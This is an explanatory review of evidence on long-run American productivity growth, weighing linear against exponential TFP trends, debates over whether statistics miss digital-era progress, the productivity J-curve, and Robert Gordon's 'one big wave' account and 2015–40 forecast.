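In Philippon's simplest test, two imaginary forecasters in 1983 have data going back to 1947. One assumes that total factor productivity will keep growing by a constant percentage, and the other by a constant amount. Both models fit the data up to 1983 equally well, but by 2019 the constant-percentage forecast is far too high, while the constant-amount forecast stays close to the actual figures.

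He then repeated the exercise year by year from 1900, updating both trends as new data arrived. The typical error of the linear forecasts was 8.6 per cent of average TFP at ten years and 14.5 per cent at twenty, compared with 10.7 and 20.9 per cent for the exponential forecasts. The linear model also did better in each of the 23 countries for which he had data back to 1890.

Tests of whether productivity growth is exponential or linear need long horizons because the two curves separate slowly. Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026), in *Is Growth Additive?*, illustrate this with growth that starts at 2 per cent. After ten years, an exponential has risen from 1 to 1.221 and a straight line to 1.200, a gap only about twice the ordinary measurement noise of 1 per cent. They therefore scored each model by how much probability its ten-year forecasts had given to the actual outcome, starting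 with odds of nine to one in favour of the exponential. The data up to 1960 did not decide between the models, but by 2022 almost all the probability had shifted to the linear one.

### How far the tests reach

Philippon finds a break in the straight-line growth of American TFP since 1890. Around 1930, the yearly gain more than tripled as factories and homes adopted electricity and the combustion engine. Using British income per person as a rough substitute for TFP, he finds earlier breaks around 1650 and 1830. These breaks weaken his case for linear growth, because a series of increasingly steep straight lines can approximate almost any rising curve, including an exponential. The linear and exponential models also made similar errors in many countries before 1914, when growth was slow.

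Jones and colleagues answer the objection for the United States since 1890 by allowing breaks in the exponential model too. The linear model still performs better, even when it has one break and the exponential model has two.

The yearly swings in American TFP growth were much larger before the Second World War than after it (4.9 against 1.5 per cent), but in absolute amounts they hardly changed. A model that assumes swings of constant absolute size can therefore get a better probability score without having a better trend. To check for this, Jones and colleagues let the noise in both models change over time and, separately, compared only the central forecasts. The linear model did better in both tests, and in the second its average squared error was less than half that of the exponential model.

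The international evidence is weaker than the number of countries suggests. Taiwan's TFP rose fivefold between 1955 and 2017 in almost a straight line, but percentage growth should slow in any economy that is catching up, whatever happens at the technological frontier. China's record, with its own break around 1980, doesn't clearly favour either model. In the 2026 tests, the linear model did worse than the exponential model in one of the 23 countries. The text names that country as Ireland, but the table of results shows Greece. In the abstract of the National Bureau of Economic Research version, Jones and colleagues claim strong evidence only for the United States, where they call growth "conditionally additive". They describe the international data as consistent with the linear model but not with the exponential one.

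Jones and colleagues also point out that professional forecasters' ten-year predictions match the linear model, but this adds little support for that model. At 1 per cent a year, linear and exponential growth differ by only half a per cent after ten years, so a forecaster who extrapolated the recent low growth rate would make nearly the same prediction.

The claim that absolute TFP gains in America have not slowed depends on whether TFP includes the effect of schooling. Philippon, like Solow, counts a better-educated workforce as part of TFP in his preferred series, and its yearly gains show no trend. Fernald's headline series, like the official one, excludes education. The line Philippon fits to the yearly gains in Fernald's series falls by about 40 per cent between 1947 and 2019, although the data are too noisy to rule out a flat line.

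The tests also do not establish that the path is exactly straight. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that they could not reject a curve that bends upwards less than an exponential does. Straightness also depends on the scale. Economists sometimes write technology as a multiplier on labour alone, which means raising A to the power 1/(1 − α). This turns a straight line in A into a curve, but an exponential remains an exponential. The finding that TFP has not grown by a constant percentage is therefore more secure than the finding that it has grown by a constant amount.

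### Why a straight line contradicts the broad thesis

Linear growth is incompatible with the broad thesis, even if the absolute gains have never shrunk. Even the constant form of the thesis requires every doubling to take the same time. On Philippon's linear postwar trend, TFP took about 41 years to double from its 1947 level, and the next two doublings would take 82 and 163 years.

Living standards would still improve by larger amounts each year, because higher TFP also makes more capital worth accumulating. With α at 0.3, a doubling of TFP eventually multiplies output per hour by about 2.7. The percentage growth rate would fall towards zero, though. Philippon calculates that, with a constant population, American output would rise by 59 per cent between 2020 and 2060 on the linear path, and roughly double if TFP kept growing at its recent average percentage rate.

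The disagreement is about the feedback on which Kurzweil bases his law. Philippon gives the example of a microscope that leads to new molecules, which improve patients' health but lead to nothing further. Exponential growth would require the molecules to help build better microscopes, and so on without end. He also considers how much higher American TFP would be today if the productivity boom of the 1930s had come twenty years earlier. The exponential model gives 58 per cent, because every later advance would have multiplied the early gain. The linear model gives about 10 per cent, which he finds much more believable.

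Philippon's breaks allow for a weaker version of the thesis. He suggests that a technological revolution has a 0.5 to 1 per cent chance of arriving in any year, and that it resets the yearly gain in TFP to a percentage of the level already reached. That percentage was 0.35 in 1650, 0.82 in 1830 and 3.26 around 1930. Even if it stopped rising, TFP would grow exponentially on average over many revolutions, though linearly between them. Kurzweil's successive paradigms follow a similar pattern, but he expects them to arrive ever faster. By 2019, American TFP had gone almost ninety years without another upward break.

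## Whether the statistics miss recent progress

Kurzweil blames the statistics for most of the slowdown in measured productivity, and some economists share his doubts. Much of the dispute is about the correction for inflation, because any error in it distorts measured real output and therefore total factor productivity (TFP).

### How a better product escapes the price index

Customer spending rises with prices as well as quantities, so statisticians divide it by a price index to get real output. If spending grows by 5 per cent and the index by 3 per cent, measured real output grows by about 2 per cent. If prices actually rose by only 2 per cent, real output grew by about 3 per cent, and the official growth figure is about one percentage point too low.

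A price index should compare products of the same quality, which is difficult when products change. Suppose this year's phone costs $500, the same as last year's, but buyers would pay a fifth more for it if both were on sale. The price of a phone of constant quality has then fallen by a sixth, but an index that treats the two models as the same product shows no change.

Wholly new products are harder still to measure, because they have no earlier price. *Introduction to "The Economics of New Goods"* (Bresnahan and Gordon, 1996) notes that the American consumer price index did not account for their value and often included them only after their prices had been falling for years. *Does the United States Have a Productivity Slowdown or a Measurement Problem?* (Byrne, Fernald and Reinsdorf, 2016) gives the example of video recorders and mobile phones, which were added to the index about a decade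 after they appeared, when their prices had fallen by around 80 per cent.

In theory, economists can fill the gap by imagining that the product was always on sale, but at a price so high that nobody bought it. Suppose that price is $500, a million people buy the product at $100, and demand rises in a straight line as the price falls. Recorded spending is then $100 million. Buyers also gain $200 million (half of $400 × 1 million) in consumer surplus, the difference between the most they would have paid and what they did pay.

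To judge the size of the bias, Bresnahan and Gordon ask whether someone with $1,000 would rather spend it from the 1893 catalogue of Sears, Roebuck, an American mail-order company, or from the 1993 edition. According to official indexes, a family in 1993 needed more than ten times the income of 1893 to live equally well. Bresnahan and Gordon guess, without survey data, that most people would say three, five or seven times. If so, the indexes overstated inflation by between 0.4 and 1.2 percentage points a year for a century, which is large compared with TFP growth of 1 or 2 per cent.

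### The price of light

William Nordhaus (1996) avoided such guesses in *Do Real-Output and Real-Wage Measures Capture Reality?* by studying lighting. Lamps have changed completely since 1800, but they still provide the same service, illumination, which can be measured in a physical unit, the lumen-hour. One lumen-hour is the light that a one-lumen source gives off in an hour.

Human Progress' *Lighting Costs Near Nothing Now* gives Nordhaus's figures for how long people had to work to buy 1,000 lumen-hours of light. It took 5.4 hours in 1800, 0.22 hours in 1900 and 0.00012 hours, or less than half a second, in 1992. The 45,000-fold fall reflects both cheaper light and higher wages.

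A conventional price index can track the prices of candles, lamp oil, gas and electricity but miss the saving when a household switches from one to another. It also misses improvements in lamps. An ordinary filament bulb produced about 14 lumens per watt in 1990, while a compact fluorescent bulb produced 68 in 1992. At a constant electricity price, switching bulbs cut the running cost of light by almost 80 per cent, but an index of electricity prices would not have changed.

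Nordhaus compared his price of light with a traditional one and found that the traditional measure had overstated price growth by a factor of 900 to 1,600 since the beginning of the nineteenth century. This is an error of 3.6 to 3.9 per cent a year over 192 years. Lighting is an extreme case, however. Bresnahan and Gordon point out that some goods, such as raw foodstuffs, have hardly changed, so an index can follow their prices quite accurately. Most of the fall in the price of light also came before the internet. Nordhaus's study therefore shows that official figures can badly understate progress, but not that they have become less accurate.

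### The case that digital goods make the error worse

Joel Mokyr (2017), an economic historian at Northwestern University, argues in *The Past and the Future of Innovation* that statistics such as total factor productivity (TFP) miss recent progress. He urges students of technology to "wean themselves of TFP-fetishism". He writes that gross domestic product, on which TFP depends, was "designed for a wheat-and-steel economy", whereas services now account for 70 to 80 per cent of value added. His examples of poorly measured progress include preventive medicine, online shopping and the improving quality of existing products. He claims that innovation itself is widening the gap between TFP and true technological change.

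Free services are the clearest example. The national accounts treat an advertising-funded search engine or social network as a supplier of advertising to businesses. Its services to users do not count as household consumption, however much people value them.

Corrado, Haskel and colleagues (2021), in *Introduction to "Measuring and Accounting for Innovation in the Twenty-First Century"*, describe other difficulties. It is hard to define a constant unit of cloud computing whose price statisticians could track. People also use home computers for tasks such as booking flights, and GDP mostly excludes unpaid work at home. In the same volume, Charles Hulten and Leonard Nakamura propose an expanded GDP that includes the benefits consumers get from cheap, plentiful information. They conclude from a series of case studies that these benefits are too large to ignore.

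### Has the error grown?

Even a large error in measuring growth cannot explain a slowdown unless the error has increased. Suppose measured growth fell from 2 per cent to 1 per cent. If the statistics missed one percentage point of growth in both periods, true growth fell from 3 per cent to 2 per cent, and the slowdown was just as large. True growth would have stayed at 3 per cent only if the error had doubled to two points, and it would have accelerated only if the error had increased by even more.

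Martin Feldstein, a Harvard economist, believed that the official productivity growth rate of 2.0 per cent a year over the sixty years to 2017 was too low, perhaps substantially. He may well have been right, but a constant underestimate would not explain why measured growth slowed. As Byrne and colleagues point out, researchers were already finding large errors in the 1990s. A commission on the consumer price index estimated in that decade that unmeasured quality change in new goods was worth at least 0.5 percentage points a year. Statisticians adopted many of its recommendations before productivity growth slowed in 2004.

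Chad Syverson (2016), in *Challenges to Mismeasurement Explanations for the U.S. Productivity Slowdown*, calculated how much output the statistics would have to be missing to explain the slowdown. American labour productivity grew by 2.8 per cent a year between 1995 and 2004, but by only 1.3 per cent a year between 2005 and the third quarter of 2015. Had productivity kept growing at the earlier pace, GDP in 2015 would have been at least $2.7 trillion higher, or about $8,400 for every American. The gap widens as long as productivity growth stays slow, and Syverson (2017) raised the estimate to $3 trillion or more in the published version.

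Syverson then looked for signs that the statistics were missing this much output from digital technology. If they were, countries that use or produce more of the technology should have larger measured slowdowns. Productivity growth slowed in 29 of the 30 countries he examined, but the size of the slowdown was unrelated to the share of households with broadband and had no significant relationship with the share of the economy devoted to information and communication technology. Broadband access is a rough measure of how much people benefit from digital services, so this evidence is suggestive rather than conclusive.

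He also considered the industries most likely to have produced the missing output: computer and electronics manufacturing, computer systems design, and the information sector, which includes software, broadcasting and telecommunications. Their real value added grew by a factor of 1.6 between 2004 and 2015. Adding the missing $2.7 trillion would raise that factor to 4.8.

A further test compares GDP with the total income earned in producing it. The two should be equal, but after 2004, measured income exceeded measured output by an average of 0.4 per cent of GDP. Such a gap would arise if firms were paying workers to make products that the firms gave away. But the gap first appeared in 1998, during the productivity boom, and it came from unusually high profits, not from wages.

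Work by Byrne and colleagues weakens Mokyr's point about services. They found that the slowdown was especially pronounced in industries that statisticians measure relatively well, including retailing and most of manufacturing. Services have grown as a share of the economy, but when Byrne and colleagues held each industry's weight at its 1987 value, the slowdown hardly changed.

### How much digital goods could supply

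Byrne and colleagues corrected the American figures for several known errors. They used better price indices for computers and communications equipment, made rougher corrections for software and specialised equipment, and added intangible investment that the national accounts omit, such as training and organisation. The table shows business-sector growth before and after these corrections.

| Measure (% a year) | 1978–95 | 1995–2004 | 2004–14 | Fall after 2004, points |
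|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labour productivity, published | 1.50 | 3.26 | 1.44 | 1.82 |
| Labour productivity, corrected | 1.80 | 3.75 | 1.62 | 2.13 |
| TFP, published | 0.53 | 1.82 | 0.49 | 1.33 |
| TFP, corrected | 0.52 | 1.74 | 0.37 | 1.37 |

The corrections raise measured labour productivity growth in every period, but they raise it most in the boom years, so the slowdown gets larger. This is partly because the United States now makes less of the equipment whose prices are hardest to measure. Domestic production of computers and communications equipment fell from 2.9 per cent of business output in the late 1990s to 0.5 per cent by 2014. If the official index missed a price fall of 10 per cent a year, measured output growth would be about 0.29 percentage points too low at the late-1990s share, but only 0.05 points too low at the 2014 share.

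The corrections matter less for TFP because they apply mostly to investment goods. A better computer adds to output when a firm builds it and to capital input when another firm uses it, and the two effects largely cancel.

Byrne and colleagues also made rough allowances for faster internet connections, online shopping, oil and gas from fracking, and errors in import prices. Together these lower labour productivity growth by about 0.1 percentage points a year in 1995–2004 and raise it by about 0.1 points afterwards. This narrows the slowdown by only 0.2 points, so it remains slightly larger than in the published figures.

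Free digital services could fill more of the gap if statisticians counted the time people spend on them. Erik Brynjolfsson and Joo Hee Oh used this time to estimate the services' value. In the version Byrne and colleagues cite, consumers gained an average of $25.2 billion more each year between 2002 and 2011, equal to about 0.3 percentage points of annual business growth. The slowdown was about 1.75 points, so free services would account for roughly a sixth of it.

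Byrne and colleagues would not add even this much to productivity. They compare using the internet to playing football with one's children, where GDP includes the ball but not the enjoyment of the game. Their narrower alternative treats free media as payment for watching advertisements. With traditional media included, this raises the level of GDP by about 0.5 per cent but adds less than 0.01 percentage points to annual productivity growth. It is reasonable to count the time-based gains as well when asking how much technology improves life, but such gains are not new, since viewers enjoyed free television long before the slowdown.

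Syverson made a more generous calculation using Austan Goolsbee and Peter Klenow's method. He valued all 10.8 hours a day that the average person spends on neither work nor personal care at the average after-tax wage of $21.90. Adding this to disposable income gives about $128,400 a year per person. In Goolsbee and Klenow's highest estimate, the internet's benefit is 3 per cent of that total, or about $3,850. Roughly 220 million more Americans had broadband at home in 2015 than in 2004, and he estimates their combined gain at $842 billion.

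This is still less than a third of the missing $2.7 trillion. Estimates based on what people would pay for broadband, rather than on the value of their time, came to at most $132 billion. Marginal Revolution's *Syverson on Productivity* (2018) quotes later remarks in which Syverson put the largest estimate at about $900 billion and the missing output at $4 trillion.

### What earlier statistics left out

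Both studies take the boom of 1995–2004 as their starting point, so their tests show that the end of the boom was real, but not that the larger slowdown of the 1970s was. According to Syverson, labour productivity grew by 1.5 per cent a year between 1974 and 1994, only slightly faster than the 1.3 per cent after 2004. Byrne and colleagues cite the economist Zvi Griliches, who found that the 1970s slowdown was concentrated in poorly measured industries.

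Robert Gordon (2016), in *Perspectives on The Rise and Fall of American Growth*, argues that the statistics missed more progress before 1970 than they do now. GDP left out much of the value of running water, waste disposal and indoor bathrooms. It also left out the fall in infant mortality, by Gordon's figures from 22 per cent in 1890 to below 1 per cent after 1950. The American consumer price index did not include cars until 1936. After the war, statisticians carefully measured improvements in new cars, and they later adjusted computer prices with hedonic indices, which estimate what buyers pay for features such as speed and memory.

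Gordon supports his argument with calculations by the economic historian Nicholas Crafts, who converted falling mortality into an equivalent gain in income. Including this gain triples the growth of American GDP per person in both 1900–29 and 1929–50. The size of the adjustment depends on the value placed on a longer life, but any substantial value would raise growth in the era of electricity and sanitation above the official figures.

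Neither infant survival nor the enjoyment of a free website is a market product, so a fair comparison must include both or neither. A comparison of market output alone still shows a slowdown after 2004, even with better price data. Including household welfare also adds a great deal to measured progress in the early twentieth century. Neither approach gives much support to the claim that progress has accelerated unnoticed.

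### The productivity J-curve

Measurement errors can also shift measured growth from one period to another. *Why Is Productivity Growth Slow?* (Syverson, 2018) lists mismeasurement and delay as separate possible explanations for slow growth. Delay means that a technology is useful but its benefits take time to appear. The productivity J-curve combines the two explanations. Firms adopting a new technology often have to retrain staff and reorganize their work. Corrado and colleagues note that national accounts generally do not count this effort as investment, or the resulting know-how as capital.

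In a hypothetical economy, 100 workers each produce 10 units a year. For two years, five of them stop producing and reorganise the work instead. Recorded annual output drops from 1,000 units to 950, and measured TFP falls by 5 per cent because the five still count as labour. In the third year they return to production, and the new organisation raises output to 1,020. Measured TFP rises by 7.4 per cent. On a chart, it forms a rough J, dipping and then rising above its starting point.

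Full accounts would include the reorganisation as 50 units of investment in each of the first two years, so measured output would not have fallen. The 20 extra units a year afterwards would be a 20 per cent return on 100 units of capital. If that is a normal return for this kind of capital, technology did not change, and the measured fall and rise in TFP were both errors.

Measured TFP growth is too low while unmeasured investment is rising quickly, and too high later, when that investment has levelled off but the capital it created is still adding to output. Byrne and colleagues describe the same sequence for investment goods whose quality improves faster than the statistics show. Correcting the error raises TFP growth at first, because output responds before capital does, but lowers it once investment and capital are growing at the same steady rate.

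In the figures that Byrne and colleagues used, hidden investment surged during the 1995–2004 boom, but for the J-curve to explain the slowdown after 2004, the surge should have come in those later years. Including intangibles added about 0.11 points to annual labour productivity growth in 1995–2004 and subtracted 0.01 points in 2004–14. It also lowered TFP growth in both periods, by 0.17 and 0.05 points, because it raised capital's contribution by more than it raised output. The correction therefore removes only 0.12 points of a TFP slowdown of about 1.3 points.

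These figures cover only the intangibles that researchers could estimate up to 2014. Byrne and colleagues accept that methods that infer hidden investment from an economic model might give different results. Even so, the falling part of the curve lasts only while unmeasured investment grows unusually fast, so it is a poor explanation for decades of slow growth. Anyone who claims that AI has brought the economy to the rising part has to separate new technological progress from the return on investment that the accounts left out.

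## Gordon's one big wave and the special century

Robert Gordon's claim that the statistics missed more progress before 1970 than they do now is part of a larger account of American history. Gordon, an economist at Northwestern University, thinks that rapid productivity growth was a single episode in the middle of the twentieth century, caused by a group of exceptionally powerful inventions, and that nothing comparable is in sight. He published the productivity figures in 1999, revised them in 2000 and built a history of living standards around them in *The Rise and Fall of American Growth* (2016).

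### One big wave

By the late 1990s, economists had spent 25 years trying to explain why productivity growth fell after about 1972. Gordon (1999), in *U.S. Economic Growth since 1870*, noted that productivity had also grown slowly in the late nineteenth century. He suggested that slow growth might be normal, and that economists should instead explain the sixty years of fast growth that began around the First World War.

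The table gives his estimates of annual TFP growth for private business outside farming and housing. The simple measure uses total hours worked and the capital stock. The adjusted measure also accounts for changes in the mix of labour and capital, and for capital left out of the usual statistics.

| Period | TFP growth, simple (%) | TFP growth, adjusted (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1871–91 | 0.56 | 0.21 |
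| 1891–1913 | 1.20 | 0.86 |
| 1913–28 | 1.43 | 1.01 |
| 1928–50 | 1.90 | 1.01 |
| 1950–64 | 2.35 | 1.86 |
| 1964–72 | 2.07 | 1.69 |
| 1972–79 | 1.12 | 1.04 |
| 1979–88 | 0.90 | 0.34 |
| 1988–96 | 0.67 | 0.26 |

On the simple measure, the growth rate rises in every period until 1964 and falls in every period after, which is why Gordon called the pattern "one big wave". An observer in 1964 would have had more than ninety years of evidence that the growth rate was rising, as the stronger form of Kurzweil's broad thesis requires. By 1996 the growth rate had lost almost all of that increase.

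The late nineteenth-century economy grew quickly mainly because it used more labour and capital. Total output grew by 4.41 per cent a year in 1871–91, faster than in 1950–64, but hours worked increased by 3.56 per cent a year and capital by 4.48 per cent. With a capital share of 0.3, these inputs account for 0.7 × 3.56 + 0.3 × 4.48, or 3.8 percentage points of output growth, which leaves TFP growth of just under 0.6 per cent a year.

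### How the corrections flatten the wave

Gordon gave more weight to the hours of better-paid workers, as Fernald does, to allow for changes in skill. He used official estimates for the years from 1950 and reworked older ones by Edward Denison, a pioneer of growth accounting, for 1913–50. He discarded some of Denison's bolder assumptions, including one that workers in 1929 were so tired that a shorter week would not have reduced output. For the years before 1913, he assumed that the quality of labour improved by 0.5 per cent a year.

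Capital needs a similar correction. Suppose investors require a return of 5 per cent. A $100 building that loses 2 per cent of its value each year must earn $7 a year, while a $100 machine that loses 20 per cent must earn $25. Firms buy the machine only if it is that much more useful while it lasts, so economists count it as supplying over three times as much capital input. American firms steadily shifted from buildings to equipment after 1935, so their capital input grew faster than their capital stock.

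Gordon also revised the estimate of capital. Statisticians usually assume that firms retire each asset at a fixed age, but during the Depression and the Second World War, firms invested little and kept old trucks, tractors and buildings in use, so Gordon kept these in his count. He added factories that the government owned and private firms ran, such as the Willow Run plant, where Ford made B-24 bombers. He also included some public roads and airways, because these had taken over work from private railways. The changes raise capital growth in 1928–50 by 1.23 percentage points a year, which at a capital share of 0.3 lowers TFP growth by almost 0.4 points. After 1950 they lower capital growth and raise TFP growth.

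With all the corrections, average TFP growth falls from 1.9 to 1.3 per cent a year in 1913–72, and from 0.9 to 0.5 per cent in 1972–96. The drop after 1972 shrinks from 1.0 to 0.8 percentage points, though it is slightly larger as a proportion of the earlier rate. The shape of the wave changes more, with growth staying near 1 per cent from 1891 to 1950 and the fast years concentrated between 1950 and 1972.

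The following year, in the fuller *Interpreting the "One Big Wave" in U.S. Long-Term Productivity Growth* (2000), Gordon estimated the changing mix of labour and capital back to 1870. The corrected wave is again flatter and begins in 1891, and TFP growth in 1972–96 is only 0.1 per cent a year. The corrections also solve the old puzzle of why output per unit of capital in the uncorrected data is twice as high after the war as in 1870–1929, which is some reason to trust them. Once Gordon counted the missing capital, the ratio was lower in 1996 than in 1870.

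Price data remained a weak point. In 1999, Gordon called 1914 to 1947, the years when the wave builds, a "black hole" in the history of prices. He had found signs that official indices understated price rises for housing and clothing between 1930 and 1970. If so, they overstated real output growth in the fast years, and part of the wave is a measurement error. By 2016 he was stressing errors in the opposite direction.

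### The special century

The 2016 book covers the whole economy and divides the years since 1890 into three periods. Gordon finds that output per hour grew by 1.50 per cent a year in 1890–1920, 2.82 per cent in 1920–70 and 1.62 per cent in 1970–2014. Education and additional capital contributed about the same amount to growth in each period, so the difference comes from TFP, which grew almost three times as fast in 1920–70 as before or after. If output per hour had continued to grow at 2.82 per cent a year after 1970, it would have been about two-thirds higher in 2014 than it actually was.

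Dormois (2017), in *The End of Modern Economic Growth as We Know It*, reports the book's TFP growth rates as 1.89 per cent a year for 1920–70, 0.57 per cent for 1970–94, 1.03 per cent for 1994–2004 and 0.4 per cent for the following decade. The rate during the digital boom of 1994–2004 was only a little over half that of 1920–70.

Gordon calls the period from 1870 to 1970 the special century, but productivity did not grow quickly throughout it. Output per hour grew slightly more slowly in 1890–1920 than after 1970. For the first half of the century, his claim rests on changes in daily life that GDP largely misses. Over the full hundred years, life expectancy at birth rose from 45 to 72, electric light became common, and appliances took over much of the hard housework. A reader can accept either the productivity figures or the claim that these gains were larger than recent ones without accepting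 the other.

William Nordhaus checked the slowdown against other data in his review of the book for The New York Review of Books. His series, which covers private and business output, shows TFP growth dropping from 1.7 per cent a year in 1890–1970 to 1.0 per cent in 1970–2014. The slowdown is about as large as in Gordon's series, and Nordhaus considers the finding "rock solid".

### Disputes about the peak

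The timing of the peak is much less certain. The 1999 article puts it in 1950–64, and the abstract of the 2000 paper puts the peak of the uncorrected wave in 1928–50. According to Modica's *Productivity and progress* (2017), the book shows TFP growth accelerating through the Depression and reaching its fastest rate in the 1940s. Gordon calls 1928–50 the "Great Leap Forward". But in his adjusted 1999 figures, TFP grew no faster in those years than in 1913–28. Nordhaus also finds no surge during the Depression and the war. One difference is that Nordhaus's series for those decades covers only private output, while the book uses GDP, which includes government output.

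Gordon attributes the mid-century jump in American productivity partly to the New Deal and the Second World War. He argues that New Deal laws strengthened unions, raised wages and shortened hours in the 1930s, which gave firms a reason to save labour. During the war, managers and workers learned better methods under pressure. The number of machine tools in American industry doubled between 1940 and 1945, and the new tools were more modern.

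The economic historian Nicholas Crafts disputes this. As Gordon reports, Crafts points out that private research, publications about new technology and highway spending all fell during the war, and that regulation grew very rapidly in the 1930s and 1940s. Crafts and his co-authors also attribute part of the measured TFP growth of 1941–47 to better education. Alexander Field, another economic historian, places the fastest progress in the 1930s, before the United States entered the war, and credits industrial research and public investment in roads.

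In the 2000 paper, Gordon added an explanation that has little to do with technology. He argued that restrictions on immigration and imports during the years of fast growth pushed up American wages, which encouraged firms to become more productive. When the country reopened to immigrants and imports, this effect faded, contributing to the slowdown after 1972. Nordhaus attributes the slowdown to "one thousand cuts", including higher energy prices, more regulation and the shift from manufacturing to services, as well as weaker inventions. The more of the rise and fall these other causes explain, the less we can infer from the wave about whether inventors have run out of great inventions.

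### Did the great inventions come together?

Gordon nevertheless gives inventions the main role. In 1999 he sorted those of the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries into four clusters:

- electricity, with its motors, lights and household appliances
- the internal combustion engine, which led to cars, aircraft, motorways, supermarkets and suburbs
- "rearranging molecules", meaning petrochemicals, plastics and medicines
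- communications and entertainment, from the telephone to television

He would add running water and sanitation to a list based on welfare instead of productivity. He considered many recent inventions "second order" by comparison. The video recorder, for example, combined television and cinema but mattered less than either.

The difficulty is the long delay between these inventions and their effect on productivity. Gordon's great inventions date mainly from the 1870s, yet productivity growth peaked in the 1940s or later. Dormois mentions a gap of forty years between New York's first generating station and a network that could supply the whole city. With such long and variable delays, a wave in productivity does not have to come from a wave of invention. Important inventions of recent decades may also not have had their main effect yet. Gordon can answer that computing has had enough time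 to show its effect. He dates the digital revolution from 1960, and its benefits also took decades to appear, but they lasted only about ten years.

In a paper on the book, Daron Acemoglu, Jacob Moscona and James Robinson wanted Gordon to link the pace of invention more closely to American institutions such as the post office. Gordon replied that institutions were fairly stable over the period, so they could not explain why electricity and the telephone arrived when they did. He thinks inventors were responding spontaneously to technological opportunities. If he is right, it will be hard to predict when the next cluster of inventions will arrive.

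### Changes that can happen only once

In a passage that Nordhaus quotes, Gordon calls the economic revolution of 1870–1970 "unrepeatable because so many of its achievements could happen only once." Motor vehicles went from non-existent to nearly universal, after which only smaller improvements remained. Passengers have travelled no faster over long distances since the first modern jets of the 1950s. Running water and electricity, another one-time change, reached most American homes between 1890 and 1940.

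Infant deaths are the clearest case. According to figures Dormois takes from the book, the fall in mortality between 1880 and 1950 saved 188 babies per 1,000 births, and the fall between 1950 and 2010 saved another 21. Fewer than 10 deaths per 1,000 births remain, so no future discovery can match even the smaller gain.

One of Gordon's examples is about work rather than technology. Modica explains that when large numbers of women took paid jobs after 1970, the extra hours kept GDP per person growing despite weaker productivity growth. That increase has largely ended, and hours per person have fallen since about 2000.

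All these quantities have an upper limit. The share of homes with running water cannot exceed 100 per cent, so it must follow something like a logistic curve. Kurzweil's theory already allows for such limits within each paradigm. The steam engine, too, could be invented only once, but electricity came after it. To predict slow growth, Gordon must therefore also claim either that no remaining human need is as large as those the great inventions met, or that no technology will soon meet such a need.

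That claim is much harder to defend. Infant mortality cannot fall much further, but many older people still die of cancer and heart disease. Life expectancy rose by 0.32 years per calendar year between 1890 and 1950, but by only 0.15 between 1950 and 1998. Unlike infant survival, however, life expectancy has no obvious limit near its present level.

Joel Mokyr objects that science advances with its tools, which keep improving. The microscope allowed biologists to find the germs that cause infectious diseases, and today's researchers have computers and gene sequencers, which their counterparts in 1870 lacked. His argument makes an end to discovery unlikely, but it does not show that productivity growth will recover, because scientific instruments also improved enormously during the decades when TFP growth slowed.

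### A narrower revolution

Gordon accepts that computing has advanced quickly. He describes growth since 1970 as both "dazzling and disappointing", because progress has been concentrated in entertainment, communication and information. Food, clothing, housing, transport, health and working conditions have improved more slowly than before. Dormois, crediting the economist Paul Krugman, illustrates this by noting that a modern kitchen has more in common with a 1950s kitchen than a 1950s kitchen had with one from the early twentieth century.

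On this view, the productivity boom of 1994–2004 came from a one-time change in office work. Electronic catalogues replaced card files, and flat screens and software replaced filing cabinets and Linotype operators, who set type by machine. Output per hour grew by 2.26 per cent a year in that decade, and growth slowed again once most offices had made the switch.

The economic historian Gregory Clark, another contributor to the debate about the book, gives two reasons to expect the effects of new technology to remain narrow. Services account for 80 per cent of the American economy, and many service jobs, such as cooking and cleaning, have changed so little that a worker from the fourteenth century could soon learn them. Companies also do more than 80 per cent of their research in industries that produce less than 5 per cent of value added. Gordon largely agrees, but he thinks Clark is too pessimistic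 in claiming that education has not progressed since the printing press.

Gordon's early assessment of the internet shows the risk of judging a technology's reach too soon. In 1999, he wrote that much of its use merely replaced one form of entertainment with another, and that computers had generated more paper. He was writing in the middle of the decade he later credited with a digital revolution in the office. The boom was short, as his argument would suggest, but his data ended in 1996 and did not show how strong it was.

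### Headwinds and the forecast

Gordon adds four "headwinds" that he expects to hold back American living standards whatever happens to technology. Education levels are rising more slowly, the large postwar generation is retiring, inequality means most of the gains go to people with high incomes, and government debt will lead to higher taxes or lower benefits.

Gordon's forecast for 2015–40 starts from annual growth of 1.38 per cent in output per hour, the average for 1970–94 and 2004–15. He leaves out the 1994–2004 boom because he considers it unlikely to recur. He then subtracts the effect of each headwind.

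| Measure (% growth a year) | 1920–2014 | Forecast, 2015–40 | How Gordon reaches the forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output per hour | 2.26 | 1.20 | 1.38 less 0.18 for education |
| Output per person | 2.11 | 0.80 | less 0.40 for fewer hours per person |
| Median income per person | 1.82 | 0.40 | less 0.40 for rising inequality |
| Disposable median income per person | 1.69 | 0.30 | less 0.10 for higher taxes or lower benefits |

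The disposable income of a typical American would rise by about 8 per cent in 25 years if it grew at 0.30 per cent a year, compared with 52 per cent at the historical rate of 1.69 per cent.

Most of this result has little to do with innovation. Education is the only headwind that Gordon subtracts from productivity. The others, which together subtract 0.90 points, concern how much people work and who receives the income. Governments can influence several of them, and Gordon recommends more spending on preschools, a higher minimum wage, tax reform and residence permits for foreign graduates. He also assumes that inequality will keep rising as fast as it did between 1975 and 2014. Nordhaus calls the forecasts "highly speculative" and stresses that they depend on many economic, fiscal and demographic forces.

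Gordon's productivity forecast depends on leaving out the boom years. If he had averaged all the years from 1970 to 2015, he would have started from about 1.58 per cent and forecast 1.40 per cent, still far below the rate of 1920–70.

### From the past to the next 25 years

The slowdown after 1970 is a historical finding that would remain true even if productivity soared tomorrow. The forecast also assumes that no new cluster of great inventions will take effect before 2040, which Gordon's history does not establish. He argues that progress comes in irregular bursts, with almost no growth for millennia before 1770, slow growth until 1870, rapid growth for a century and slower growth since. If so, a slow period is weak evidence of when the next burst will begin.

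His method would have failed at both turning points of the wave. A forecaster in 1891 who extended the simple TFP growth rate of the previous twenty years would have predicted 0.56 per cent, but the rate over the next 22 years was 1.20 per cent. A forecaster in 1972 who extended the latest rate would have predicted 2.07 per cent, almost twice the 1.12 per cent that followed. In the long stretches between turning points, however, it is sensible to assume that little will change.

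Thomas Philippon guesses that a technological revolution has a 0.5 to 1 per cent chance of starting in any year, which implies roughly a 12 to 22 per cent chance of at least one over 25 years. If he is right, the slow growth Gordon predicts is the most likely outcome, but there is a substantial chance of a much better one.

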